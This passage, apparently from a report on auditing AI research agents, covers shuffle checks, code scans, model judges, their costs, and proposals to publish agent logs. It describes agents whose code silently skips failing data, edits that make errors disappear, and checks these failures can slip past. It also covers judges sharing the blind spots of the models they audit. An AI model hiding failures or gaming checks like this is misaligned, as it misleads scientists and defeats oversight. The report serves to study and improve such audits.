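Five of the 11 datasets passed both checks. The paper's abstract states that a positive conclusion wasn't well supported in the other six. The agent's average answer was already "no" in five of those six, so the checks could have overturned a average answer of "yes" in at most one. In two of those five, the real pattern is the opposite of the one the question asks about, so "no" may be correct. A user who ran the agent once could still have received a "yes" by chance.

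Only the sixth dataset, on Californian schools, showed the problem the second check is designed to find. The agent's answers averaged 55.8, a weak yes, but varied widely, and the overlap with the shuffled data was 0.28. The paper also reports that the agent's stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were.

The method would catch some hidden failures and miss others. An agent that invents warming mountain stations would still find some warming after the real temperatures were shuffled, so the overlap would be high and the method would catch it. The program that skips those stations would pass both checks, because the seven lowland stations really have warmed and the trend disappears when their data are shuffled. Its answer to "have the stations warmed?" is right, and the method doesn't test the size of the trend.

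### Cost and shared blind spots

A code scan is free and takes seconds, so there is little reason not to run one. Checks that use a model cost more. *TestJack*'s faster version cost about $4,000 on three of its benchmarks, 85% less than the full audit. The full audit therefore cost roughly $26,000 for 2,931 solutions, or about $9 each, which is affordable for one important analysis but expensive to repeat for every draft. The faster version found 72% of what the full audit found, but only half of its refutations matched the full audit's. The shuffling check needs 200 runs of the agent for a single question, which is practical for a ten-minute analysis but not for one that takes a day.

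A model that audits another model may share its weaknesses. Ghosh's judge belonged to the same model family as the agents it judged, and *TestJack* used GPT-5.5 to audit solutions by GPT-5.5 and other models. Neither study tested whether a judge from another developer would have caught different errors.

The special cases in these studies are also unusually easy for a judge to catch because they contradict a written description of the task, which a swallowed exception often doesn't. A judge that learned from the same public code as the agent may see "if a file does not load, skip it" as good practice and approve it. Asking the judge a specific question, such as whether all ten files contribute to the mean, would help. Some judges also read the agent's private reasoning, but this becomes less useful as models write reasoning that people can't easily follow.

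Fixed rules also miss some problems, but their gaps don't come from a model's training. A model judge combined with a count of the stations is therefore likely to catch more than two model judges of the same kind.

### Proposals to publish the logs

Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require and audit the full logs and code for any research an AI system has done on its own. Their results support the requirement well, since an auditor with only the paper did no better than chance. Auditing is harder to put into practice while the auditor wrongly flags 30% of sound work.

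*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in computing. Of these, 83% had published their code, but only 38% had published the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small and includes two systems that predate the current kind of language model, though excluding them did not change the pattern.

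A rule on logs would have some drawbacks. Logs can be very long, and they may contain patient data or passwords that authors have to remove first. If authors may edit a log, readers can't tell whether they removed anything else. Signing the original log, as Ghosh does, would let an editor with access to it check for other changes, but only if the signing happens during the run. Journals would also need to specify what a log must include. The agents in *Into the Unknown* were told to submit their logs, but nearly all of their submissions had inadequate files or records.

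The proposal would also leave out most scientists who use these tools, because it covers only research that AI systems do on their own. The climate scientist who asked an assistant for one short program would not have to submit anything, even though the assistant's log contains the command that first failed on "3,7" and the edit that made the error go away.
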